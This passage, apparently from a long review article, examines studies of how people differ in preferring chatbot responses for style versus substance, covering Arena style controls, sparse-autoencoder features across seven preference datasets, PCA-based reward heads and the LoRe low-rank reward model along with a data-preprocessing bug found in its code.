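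| Links | 2.25 | 0.077 | 0.17 |
| Bold text | 0.068 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Assertive wording | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Reading ease | 0.036 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Tables | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Lists, both kinds | 0.035 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Tentative wording | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Headers and tone | | | 0.00 |
| **All style features** | | | **1.00** |
| **Accuracy** | 0.66 | 1.47 | **0.97** |

Style and accuracy contribute about equally. The total variance of 2.0 squared logits corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 logits, which is a substantial disagreement. If the average voter is indifferent between two responses, voters one standard deviation to either side of the average pick the first response 80% and 20% of the time.

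The split is about equal, with style at 51%, only if length, both kinds of wording and links all count as style. Length and wording are borderline, and a link can add content by pointing the reader to a source. Together these features contribute 0.46, and if they don't count as style, style's share falls to 27%.

Several weaknesses affect the calculation:

- Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so the true differences are smaller than the table assumes. When Fradkin and colleagues had nine chatbots answer 497 prompts five times each, the prompt alone accounted for 44% of the variance in how much an average voter would like the response. This lowers all the contributions, and changes the shares if responses resemble each other more in some features than in others.
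- The loss for an accuracy score of 0 is imprecise because at most about 1% of responses receive that score. Its estimate is 5.2 with a standard error of 0.88. Allowing for this and for rounding in the published shares, the contribution of accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2.
- The table describes an average prompt. Accuracy matters much more for some prompts than for others, and squaring gives those prompts extra influence. If the prompt scores follow bell curves, averaging over prompts nearly doubles the contribution of accuracy.
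- The bell curve may describe the weights on accuracy badly. In the better-fitting version with three groups, their variance is about 3.8 instead of 0.66, which would make accuracy the larger source of disagreement by far if the losses stayed the same.
- The model assumes that a person's taste for one feature is unrelated to their taste for another. If people who like bold text also like lists, formatting contributes more than the table shows, because the two often occur together.

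Most of these problems either affect both sides or make accuracy's share look too small, so style probably accounts for about half of the measured disagreement or less.

### Disagreement that the model can't detect

Caoui concludes that people's tastes differ mainly over style. That is partly because the model's only measures of substance describe the chatbot as a whole, such as its average benchmark score, and voters hardly differ in the weight they give that score. Fradkin and colleagues also find almost no spread (0.02) in the weight people give benchmark scores. But only 9% of the variance in judged accuracy is between chatbots, and the rest is between responses by the same chatbot. When they scored each response for accuracy, people disagreed about as much over accuracy as over all thirteen style features together.

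Neither model contains a feature for moral, political or religious outlook, so neither could have found a disagreement about values. Suppose Ada and Ben from the earlier example vote on pairs of replies on Arena. The replies in each pair have the same length and format, but one offers religious comfort and the other secular comfort. Ada and Ben consistently choose differently, but the model gives both replies nearly the same score, so it treats their votes as coin flips. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of this apparent randomness may come from preferences or response features they didn't model.

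Such preferences could account for some of the variation that the model leaves unexplained. In a model of this kind, the unexplained part of the choice between two responses has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3 squared logits. Style and accuracy together contribute about 2.0, so most of the variation in how people vote on a given pair remains unexplained. Some of it is surely carelessness or passing mood, and the model can't show how much, if any, reflects values.

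Disagreement about values is unlikely to be a large part of this on Arena, however, because few prompts raise questions about values. In the English-language data, 38% of the classified prompts ask for information, 19% for help with writing, 16% for practical guidance, 13% for code and 7% for mathematics. Ordinary replies also tend to share an outlook, as the coverage measurements showed. On a platform where people often asked for moral advice and received varied answers, adding a feature for values might change the result as much as adding accuracy did here.

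The spreads also don't show whether a person's tastes last. A voter might want a table on Monday, when comparing phones, and plain prose on Tuesday, when writing to a friend. Fradkin and colleagues treat votes as independent, so any part of that change that the prompt scores miss counts as a difference between people. The spreads therefore measure how much tastes vary from vote to vote, and lasting differences between people could be considerably smaller.

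### Choosing a chatbot for each user

Fradkin and colleagues used the estimates to simulate users and test how much a service could gain by adapting to them. If every user had to keep one of ten chatbots for all prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the best choice for the average user, but a different chatbot would be best for 53% of users. That share was 27% when the simulated users differed only in their style tastes, and 47% when they differed only in their tastes for attributes of the chatbot.

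Tastes for attributes have more effect because they apply to every response a chatbot gives, while length and formatting also vary from one response to the next. The largest of these tastes are for chatbots that reason before answering and for chatbots that can process a lot of text at once. Most Arena conversations have a single turn, as Caoui notes, so voters rarely use that second ability. A taste for it probably reflects some other quality that those chatbots share, such as thoroughness, a manner of writing or even an outlook. Because it isn't clear what these tastes consist of, the 47% is not evidence for either style or values.

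A service can also satisfy style tastes without switching chatbots. The researchers wrote up to four instructions for each of 100 simulated users, based on the user's strongest style tastes, such as avoiding emoji or keeping answers short, and gave these to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The intended user preferred the adapted response to an ordinary one 68% of the time, while the average user preferred it 49% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the preference model scores a response higher for including a link, whether or not the link works.

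These percentages come from scoring responses with the estimated tastes, not from votes by real users. They also assume that the service knows each user's tastes and that those tastes persist. Learning tastes from choices is slow. After 40 simulated choices between randomly paired chatbots, the average correlation between a user's estimated and true tastes was only 0.39. But when the service selected which chatbots to compare, instructions based on 40 choices still gave 63% of the gain from instructions based on the true tastes.

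### Personal rankings for 115 Arena voters

A more direct approach is to rank the chatbots separately for each voter and see how much the rankings differ. Gârbacea and colleagues did this for the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early release of Arena data covering 20 chatbots. They computed each person's ranking with two methods and compared it with the ranking for all voters, using only the chatbots that person had judged.

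The first method was Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts both ratings after every comparison. The average rank correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relationship. The second method fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's votes, and the average correlation with the overall rankings was only 0.04. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings do not reflect most users' preferences.

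Random error could explain much of this. The average voter in the sample submitted 59 different prompts, and each comparison involves two of the 20 chatbots, so a typical chatbot appeared in about six comparisons per person. With six comparisons, the standard error of a chatbot's score is at least 0.8 logits. If all voters had the same tastes and the chatbots' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, chance alone would lower the correlation between personal rankings and the true ranking to about 0.6. The study doesn't compare its results with a baseline that assumes identical tastes.

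The gap between the two methods also points to error, because both used the same votes and a real difference in taste should appear in both. With so few votes, a Bradley-Terry model can give an extreme score to a chatbot that happened to win or lose all its comparisons, while Elo limits how far each vote can move a rating. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. But a correlation near zero would mean that active voters barely agreed on which chatbots were better, and the Elo results contradict that.

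Personal rankings also mix what people like with what they ask about. One voter asked mostly about history, government and civilisation, while another asked about more than 20 topics. A chatbot that knows a lot of history would rank higher for the first voter even if both had identical tastes.

Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict each voter's personal ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone. The test included only 18 voters, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, which tends to make results look better than they would be for new people. They also used the style of the voters' prompts, not of the responses, so even a reliable prediction would not show whether voters favoured a chatbot for its formatting,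 accuracy or outlook.

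## Features found in seven datasets without naming them first

A list of features chosen in advance can leave out values altogether, as Fradkin and colleagues' list did. Such a list also misses tastes nobody thought to look for, such as a dislike of luxury travel tips.

Movva and colleagues instead had an algorithm find the features and a language model describe them afterwards. They applied this method to seven datasets: Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, pairs of Reddit comments with very different numbers of upvotes, and two training collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. They kept only English conversations. They also removed prompts with one correct answer, such as mathematics questions, because embeddings probably carry little information about correctness. Their analysis therefore largely excludes disagreement over accuracy.

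### From two embeddings to a named feature

An embedding model from OpenAI turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. The result, e, represents how the two responses differ, but no person can read it. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, rewrites e as a combination of a few features. In simplified form,

e ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_32 d_32.

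Each d is a fixed direction in embedding space, so each one is an axis. Each z is the value of that feature for a given pair. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the values, to bring the sum as close as possible to e across the whole dataset. The network may use only about four features per pair and must set the other values to zero, which makes each direction more likely to stand for one recognisable difference.

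Suppose reply A recommends a second-hand suit in a paragraph and reply B recommends tuxedos in a bulleted list. A feature for prose might then be +2 and one for sustainability +3, with nearly all others at zero. If the replies swapped places, the values would become −2 and −3.

Movva and colleagues settled on 32 features after trying up to 128. With more features, a larger share were redundant or hard to describe, and the larger sets predicted choices no better. The number is still a judgment call, because in Community Alignment 128 features included 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 when the limit was 32.

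To name a feature, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes what distinguishes the responses, repeating this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then checks each description on 300 other pairs by marking which response fits it better, if either does. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed.

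The test is not very demanding, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average correlation was 0.33, so a label such as "emphasizes sustainability" is only a rough guide to what a feature measures. Different features can also get the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features from inside language models that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 101 features were called "plural nouns". This is less of a problem with 32 features, of which an average of 18 were both well described and distinct in meaning.

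Up to this point the method uses no votes, so the features describe only response variation. Votes come in at the last step, a regression for each feature:

P(A over B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ).

As before, ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the average preference for the feature with length held fixed. Movva and colleagues also express the effect as a change in win rate. A change of +19 points means that a response wins about 59.5% of the time when it has more of the feature than its competitor and about 40.5% when it has less.

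### How much of people's choices the features capture

Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict choices, and scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that, given one random pair in which A won and another in which B won, the model gave A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares the features with the full embeddings and with a reward model trained on the same dataset. The last column shows the features' improvement over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's improvement.

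| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | Sparse features | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain, which is a lot for about four active features per pair. But in Community Alignment, the features miss nearly a third of what a reward model can predict, and we don't know whether that part concerns style or substance. Some of it may depend on how well a response fits its prompt, which the features can't capture because the autoencoder doesn't take the prompt as input.

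The features also correspond to reasons people gave. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model checked 5,000 of them against the four features most active in each pair and found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the most active feature was the one for lists versus prose. The rate for random features is high because labels like "concrete, practical suggestions" fit many explanations.

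Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 strongest sparse features predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 proposed principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly with specifics. None covered the preference for headings, lists and bold text in Arena, which was one of the strongest sparse features there. The method of discovery can therefore affect whether a style axis appears at all.

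### Three style features out of thirty-one

The features confirm that replies differ mostly in style, tone and refusal in PRISM, and mostly in topic and values in Community Alignment. Several PRISM features concern whether the model engages with the question. One separates substantive answers about abortion from evasive ones, and others track whether the model mentions being an AI or declines to give an opinion.

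Community Alignment has 31 features with reliable descriptions. Only three are clearly about style: prose instead of lists, unstructured prose instead of an outline or letter template, and impersonal wording. Two more, hedging and optimistic framing, are borderline. The other 26 concern what the reply recommends or discusses. Most of these are subjects such as food, outdoor activities, time management and budget options rather than moral stands, but some are closer to values, such as respect for authority, social justice and spiritual reflection. The instruction to write replies with "diverse values" evidently produced many differences in topic as well.

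### Average preferences for style and substance

The next table shows some of the largest average effects, along with a few smaller ones that help compare the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Refusal of the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 |
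| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | No opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |

Average preferences clearly concern both style and substance. The 19-point estimate for formatting in Arena is far larger than the estimates from Arena's own style control, in which one standard deviation more of headers, lists or bold text each moved the win rate by less than a percentage point. One likely reason is that Movva and colleagues don't control for which chatbot wrote each response. If better chatbots also format more heavily, the estimate for formatting includes the effect of their other strengths, as it did in the Compar:IA data before the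 adjustment for model identity.

The average preference can also reverse between datasets. Arena voters favour an informal tone, while PRISM participants dislike it. In HH-RLHF, responses that comply with violent or illegal requests lose, but many of the refusals that Arena voters reject were responses to sexual or otherwise harmful requests. The average preference for refusal therefore depends on who is voting and what they asked for.

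Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders inside language models, where the features number in the thousands. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens such features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models to fit the preferences in the UltraFeedback dataset. They then switched off its control over one group of features at a time. Losing control of style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, worsened the fit by 2.54 in the smaller model and 0.75 in the larger one. Losing control of features for concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty worsened it by only 0.05 and 0.21. Per feature, the effect of style was about 37 times as large in the smaller model and 6 times as large in the larger one.

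These figures describe average preferences, and the scores in this version of UltraFeedback come from a reward model, so they may exaggerate how much people care about style. The fit also left the larger model unable to solve any problems on a standard test of school mathematics.

Reward models contain features of both kinds. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature for privacy, respect and responsible communication and another for structured, analytical content, both associated with preferred responses. *SteerRM* (2026) presents a method that identifies formatting features by comparing responses written in different formats to see which features change, then suppresses those features whenever the reward model scores a response.

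### When a value label reflects irrelevance

Movva and colleagues looked at the response pairs behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one reply was about tuxedos and the other was about putting sustainability first, even for formal events. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the penalty, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

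The same problem probably affects other value features in this dataset. Llama wrote these replies under an instruction to express diverse values, and one way to do that with an ordinary request is to bring in a value the user never asked about. The feature for cultural or spiritual reflections lowers the win rate by 25 points, but its description contrasts such reflections with "concrete, practical details". An annotator who rejects the reflections may be secular, or may just want the details.

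### The spread between annotators

To measure how much people differ, Movva and colleagues replaced the shared weight β in their regression with a personal weight β_a for each Community Alignment annotator. In this random-slopes model, τ is the standard deviation of the personal weights. The researchers first fitted a separate regression to each annotator's choices, which gave an estimated weight and a standard error for each person. To estimate τ, they then calculated how much the estimated weights varied beyond what random error would produce. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, for example, τ would be √(0.50² − 0.27²) = 0.42.

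The table shows the five features with the largest spread. Each feature is measured in standard deviations, so the spreads are comparable. The 18% in the last column is the researchers' estimate, and the other percentages follow from the mean and spread.

| Feature | Mean | Spread | Annotators with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Unstructured prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
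| Concrete suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Annotators' weights vary nearly twice as much for prose versus lists as for any other feature. This feature is active in 16% of pairs, so a typical active value is about 2.5 standard deviations. In such a pair, an annotator with an average weight picks the prose reply about 28% of the time. That rises to 53% for an annotator whose weight is one standard deviation higher and falls to 12% for one whose weight is one standard deviation lower.

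This is the strongest evidence so far that people differ over style, because almost everything about the dataset favoured the opposite result. The replies were supposed to differ in values, only three of the 31 features are clearly about style, and the instructions told annotators to consider their values. Lists can't have ranked first because the replies differed in little else. However, the supplied prompts avoided politics, so the differences in values were mild, and sharper ones might have divided people more.

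The ranking of features is also fairly stable. Movva and colleagues randomly split the annotators with at least 200 annotations in half and estimated the spreads in each half. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.77.

### One large style axis and many small ones

The most divisive feature, prose versus lists, concerns style. Squaring the spreads again to estimate roughly how much each feature contributes to disagreement gives 0.18 for this feature and 0.19 for the next four together. Three of those four concern content, so most of the disagreement isn't necessarily about style.

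Movva and colleagues report spreads only for the top five and bottom five features. The other 21 spreads must lie between 0.08 and 0.21, so the three style features account for between 18% and 47% of the disagreement. The share is highest if impersonal wording has a spread of 0.21 and the other 20 unreported features have 0.08, and lowest if those values are reversed. Counting hedging and optimistic framing as style would raise the upper limit to 56%.

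This calculation treats the features as independent, but the researchers estimated each spread in a separate regression, so some disagreement is counted more than once. For instance, replies full of spiritual reflections tend to lack concrete suggestions, so a single taste for practical advice could contribute to several content features. Even so, style probably accounts for less than half of the disagreement these features capture, much as in the Arena data. Most of the rest is about content, only some of which concerns values.

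### Differences between demographic groups

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the average weight on each feature differs by age, country, education, gender or politics. They found 17 clear differences, 13 of which are about content.

| Grouping | Features whose weight differs |
|---|---|
| Age | Prose or lists |
| Gender | Prose or lists; well-being and relaxation |
| Education | Prose or lists; concrete suggestions; cultural or spiritual reflections; technology |
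| Country | Outline or letter template; traditional and cautious choices; gradual preparation; sustainability; technology |
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections; sustainability; community; technology; food |

No style feature differs clearly by politics. If sustainability were only a sign of an irrelevant reply, we would not expect political groups to weight it differently, unless some groups asked for it more often or were more patient with digressions. The political differences are therefore some evidence that part of the spread in the sustainability and spirituality features reflects values.

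The statistical test probably overstates how certain the differences are. The formulas for this comparison have no term for the individual annotator, so 200 choices by one person count as much as single choices by 200 people. If a few prolific annotators in one age group prefer prose, the whole group will seem to prefer it. This risk is greatest for features on which individuals differ most, so the results for prose versus lists are the least secure. The published results also show only how certain each difference is, not its size or direction.

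### Adapting to one taste

A feature can divide annotators without helping to predict their later choices, so Movva and colleagues tested whether an annotator's preference for lists or prose carries over to new conversations. They first fitted a model with the same weights for everyone to the choices of the less active annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they then estimated a personal weight for prose versus lists from between one and 16 conversations, keeping all other weights the same for everyone, and predicted the choices in that person's remaining conversations.

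With 16 conversations, the researchers raised AUC by up to 1.1%, or about 0.01. When they used only a few, the gain was larger if they picked conversations whose replies differed most in this feature. The gain is small, but the feature is active in only 16% of pairs, and a personal weight can't change the prediction for the rest. By contrast, Eldagla and colleagues gave each annotator in this dataset a whole personal direction instead of one adjusted weight, and these personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.0007.

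The result shows that a preference for lists or prose lasts from one conversation to the next. It doesn't show that preferences about style last longer than preferences about values, because Movva and colleagues don't report the same test for sustainability or spirituality. They add that most annotators made too few choices to estimate many personal weights at once.

### Features that people can read and features that predict

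Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tested whether other methods would find better features. They combined 27,734 pairs of responses from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in each pair. Each model agreed with the human choices about 70% of the time and with the other two models about 82% of the time.

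Some differences between people and models concern substance. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less favourable than people to responses that fulfil harmful requests, by about six points of win rate. All three models preferred responses built on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. A dataset that uses AI judges instead of people could therefore misrepresent human preferences about substance as well as formatting.

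The researchers compared five ways of finding 32 features. The first uses a sparse autoencoder. The simplest alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the response differences vary most. A third method trains a larger autoencoder and keeps the 32 features that best predict the judge's choices. The two supervised methods first train a neural network to predict those choices, then apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to its internal representation. The table shows how many features had a description that passed a check on new pairs, and how well all 32 predicted the AI judges' choices.

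| Method | Features with a valid description | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, best 32 features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The sparse autoencoder predicts about as well as PCA and gives more than four times as many readable features. Movva and colleagues found a similar gap on their seven datasets, where on average, 4.9 of 32 PCA features passed their check, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder.

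The supervised methods predict choices far better, but hardly any of their features have a valid description, so researchers can't yet classify most of them as style or substance. Part of the predictive advantage may come from the prompt, which only the supervised network sees. It can learn, for example, that a list suits a packing question better than a condolence message. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the advantage to relationships that a weighted sum of differences can't express.

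## Axes found by principal components and low-rank reward models

Movva et al. and Wedgwood et al. tried principal component analysis (PCA), but few of the features it produced had a description that passed their checks. Other researchers still use PCA, or related methods called low-rank reward models, to reduce a large set of preference pairs to a few axes. These axes come without names, so researchers have to interpret an axis before they can call it "style" or "values".

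### PCA on four preference pairs

PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Suppose we describe replies by only two numbers, their length and how religious they are. For each of four pairs of replies, we subtract the rejected reply's numbers from the chosen reply's.

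| Pair | Difference in length (tens of words) | Difference in religious content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the two vary together. The average squared difference is 8.5 for length and 4 for religious content, and the average product of the two differences is 3, so the rows of Σ are (8.5, 3) and (3, 4).

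The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. The matrix stretches (2, 1) by a factor of 10, to (20, 10), and (1, −2) by a factor of 2.5, to (2.5, −5). Each factor equals the variance along that direction, so the first component, (2, 1), accounts for 10 / (10 + 2.5) = 80% of the variation.

Longer and more religious replies score higher on this component. It combines a style feature (length) with a value feature (religiousness) because the two tend to occur together in these replies, so it would be wrong to call it either a style axis or a value axis.

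The result also depends on the units. If we measured length in single words instead of tens of words, the first component would point almost exactly along length. The same is true of embeddings, even though nobody chooses their units. Differences that the language model happens to represent with large numbers dominate the first components, whether or not people care about them.

The votes have almost no influence on the components. If the annotator in pair 1 had chosen the other reply, the differences would be −4 and −2 instead of 4 and 2, but their squares and their product would be the same. If Ada picks the religious reply in a pair and Ben picks the secular one, their votes contribute the same amount to the matrix as two votes for the same reply. PCA on such data therefore describes how responses vary, and can't distinguish annotators who agree from annotators who disagree.

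PCA software usually starts by subtracting the average difference between chosen and rejected replies from every pair's difference, so votes can have a small effect through that average. But this step removes the average, which is a simple measure of the average preference.

### Decomposed Reward Models

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to 550,000 preference pairs. Some pairs came from HH-RLHF, where people made the choices, and some from UltraFeedback, where a GPT model did. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. The result had 2,048 dimensions with the smaller of their two main models and 4,096 with the larger, and PCA produced one component per dimension.

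Luo and colleagues use each component as a reward head, the final layer that turns an embedding into a score. A response's score is how far its embedding extends along the component. PCA does not determine which end of a component is better, so they include each component in both directions. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

Their argument for treating components as preferences starts from ordinary reward-model training, which looks for the direction w that best predicts the choices. If z is the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings, training maximises the average of log σ(w · z), minus a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps w small. Luo and colleagues assume that the average of z is zero and approximate the logistic function for small scores. The best w then satisfies

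Σw = (2λ / c) w,

where c is a constant from the approximation. This has the form of the equation that defines an eigenvector, so they conclude that preference learning and PCA are approximately linked.

This argument is undermined by the constant c being negative. For small x, 1 − σ(x) is about 1/2 − x/4, so c is −1/4. A nonzero w would then have to be a direction with negative variance, which doesn't exist, so the only solution is w = 0. In the four invented pairs, for example, people chose the longer reply twice and the shorter one twice, and they split evenly on the more religious reply too. There is no average preference to learn, but PCA still finds a first component. If w must instead have length one, the same approximation favours the direction with the least variance, not the most.

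If the average difference m is not zero, the approximate solution satisfies

(Σ/4 + 2λI) w = m/2,

where I is the identity matrix. A component along which chosen and rejected responses don't differ on average then gets no weight, however large its variance. Any resemblance between a leading component and a learned preference must therefore come from the particular data and embeddings, not from a general link between the two methods.

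### What the heads predict

Luo and colleagues tested the heads on the RewardBench benchmark and on five categories from another, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). The table compares the best of the top 100 heads with a single head trained on the same data in the usual way. Both use embeddings from the smaller reward model, Gemma-2B-RM.

| Category | Trained head | Best PCA head | Number of the best head |
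|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 0 |
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% | 0 and 8 |
| Reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% | 32 |
| RPR overall | 71.4% | 73.5% | 0 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

Head 0, the direction of greatest variance, performs best overall on both benchmarks. Luo and colleagues take this as support for the link with preference learning. Head 0 more likely performs best because the embeddings come from a model already trained as a reward model. That training pushes good and bad responses apart, so the difference between them may well be the largest source of variation.

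Luck alone does not explain the high scores on single categories. Each RPR category has only a little over 80 pairs, but the best of 100 heads guessing at random would still get only about 64% right. Head 9 clearly captures a difference between humorous and other responses. The exact margins over the trained head are less reliable, because the researchers picked the best of many heads using the same pairs they scored it on.

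Head 9 is harder to interpret. It is the best head for humour and ties for the best on user-friendliness, so it might track a casual tone, short sentences or something else the two share. Head 12 likewise leads on storytelling and creativity. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine the heads individually to find out which preference each represents.

The choice of categories also limits what a component can be named. Four of the five RPR categories are largely about how a response is written, and the fifth is scientific rigour. RewardBench adds safety, which can involve values, but neither set of categories in the table covers religion, politics or moral outlook. If a component separated religious advice from secular advice, this procedure would still name it after whichever category it predicted best. The mostly stylistic names are therefore weak evidence that the components are mostly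 stylistic.

Luo and colleagues then adapted the heads to each category, treating it as a new user. They scored 100 heads on five example pairs and gave more weight to those that predicted the examples well. On RPR, the weighted combination was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the trained head. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 77.1% or 84.8%, depending on how the researchers drew them. So a large part of the gain comes from fitting a varied set of directions to a few examples, and principal components are a better set than random ones.

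The PCA pools everyone's pairs, and the "users" in the test are categories such as humour, so the experiment doesn't measure any individual's tastes. The results show that embeddings contain directions related to humour and creativity, but they don't show that people disagree about either.

### LoRe

Low-rank reward models use the identity of the person who made each choice. They borrow an idea from recommender systems, which use many people's ratings to predict what one person will like. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each response, a low-rank model assumes that every row can be reproduced by combining the same few base rows in different proportions.

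Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this to chatbot responses. In their model, person u's score for a response is

score_u = w_u1 s_1 + w_u2 s_2 + … + w_uB s_B.

Each base score s is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the response's embedding, and it is the same for everybody. Only the personal weights w_u1 to w_uB differ between people. The B directions that define the base scores are called the basis, and B is the rank. Training learns the basis and everyone's personal weights together. For a new person, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and estimates only the personal weights.

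The assumption reduces the amount of data needed. Fitting a separate direction for each of 643 people would mean estimating about 2.6 million numbers. With ten base scores, LoRe estimates about 47,000, and only ten of those are specific to each person. This reduction matters in PRISM, where the researchers had fewer than four training examples per person on average. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* makes a similar assumption and infers a new user's weights from about ten responses.

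LoRe also requires each person's weights to be zero or positive and to sum to one, so each person's taste is a blend of the base tastes and can't reverse any of them. If the basis contains only a preference for religious advice, Ben can't have a negative weight on it, so LoRe needs a second base score that rewards secular advice. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated annotators with opposing tastes, LoRe predicted 51% of the annotators' choices with one base score and 89% with two.

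Bose and colleagues reported results on three datasets:

- On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices, both for people in the training data and for new people. An ordinary reward model shared by everyone predicted 64.0% and 61.0%.
- On comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 workers, LoRe predicted 66.5% of choices and the shared model 63.7%, when training used 150 examples per person.
- On simulated users with very diverse tastes, LoRe scored 93.8% and the shared model 86.4%. The researchers had built each user as a blend of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes.

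Bose and colleagues did not name the base scores that LoRe learned, so even if these gains are real, they could come from style, values or anything else that an embedding represents.

### The preprocessing fault in LoRe

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the code released with LoRe when they used LoRe as a baseline for their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected text it prepared for the embedding model included the list's brackets and quotation marks. For example, "Restart it" would become "['Restart it']".

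These brackets and quotation marks, which no annotator had seen, appeared in every rejected response and in no chosen one, so a direction that detected them could perfectly separate chosen from rejected responses. During training, all the base directions converged on it. Because each person's weights must sum to one, blending identical directions gives that same direction, so everyone ended up with the same learned preferences.

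With the faulty code, accuracy on held-out choices was about 98%. Testing on new pairs didn't expose the problem, because the same code had processed those pairs and left the same marks in them. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. The correction also removed 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response. The faulty code had embedded each missing response as an empty pair of brackets.

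Eldagla and colleagues also corrected an error in a step of the code meant to keep the basis close to the pretrained model's own scoring direction. The step loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of that direction.

Eldagla and colleagues write that, according to private correspondence with LoRe's authors, the preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies. It isn't clear by how much, since the published figure for PRISM is 71.0%, not 98%. Until corrected figures are available, that result is not good evidence that a few shared axes explain how people in PRISM differ.

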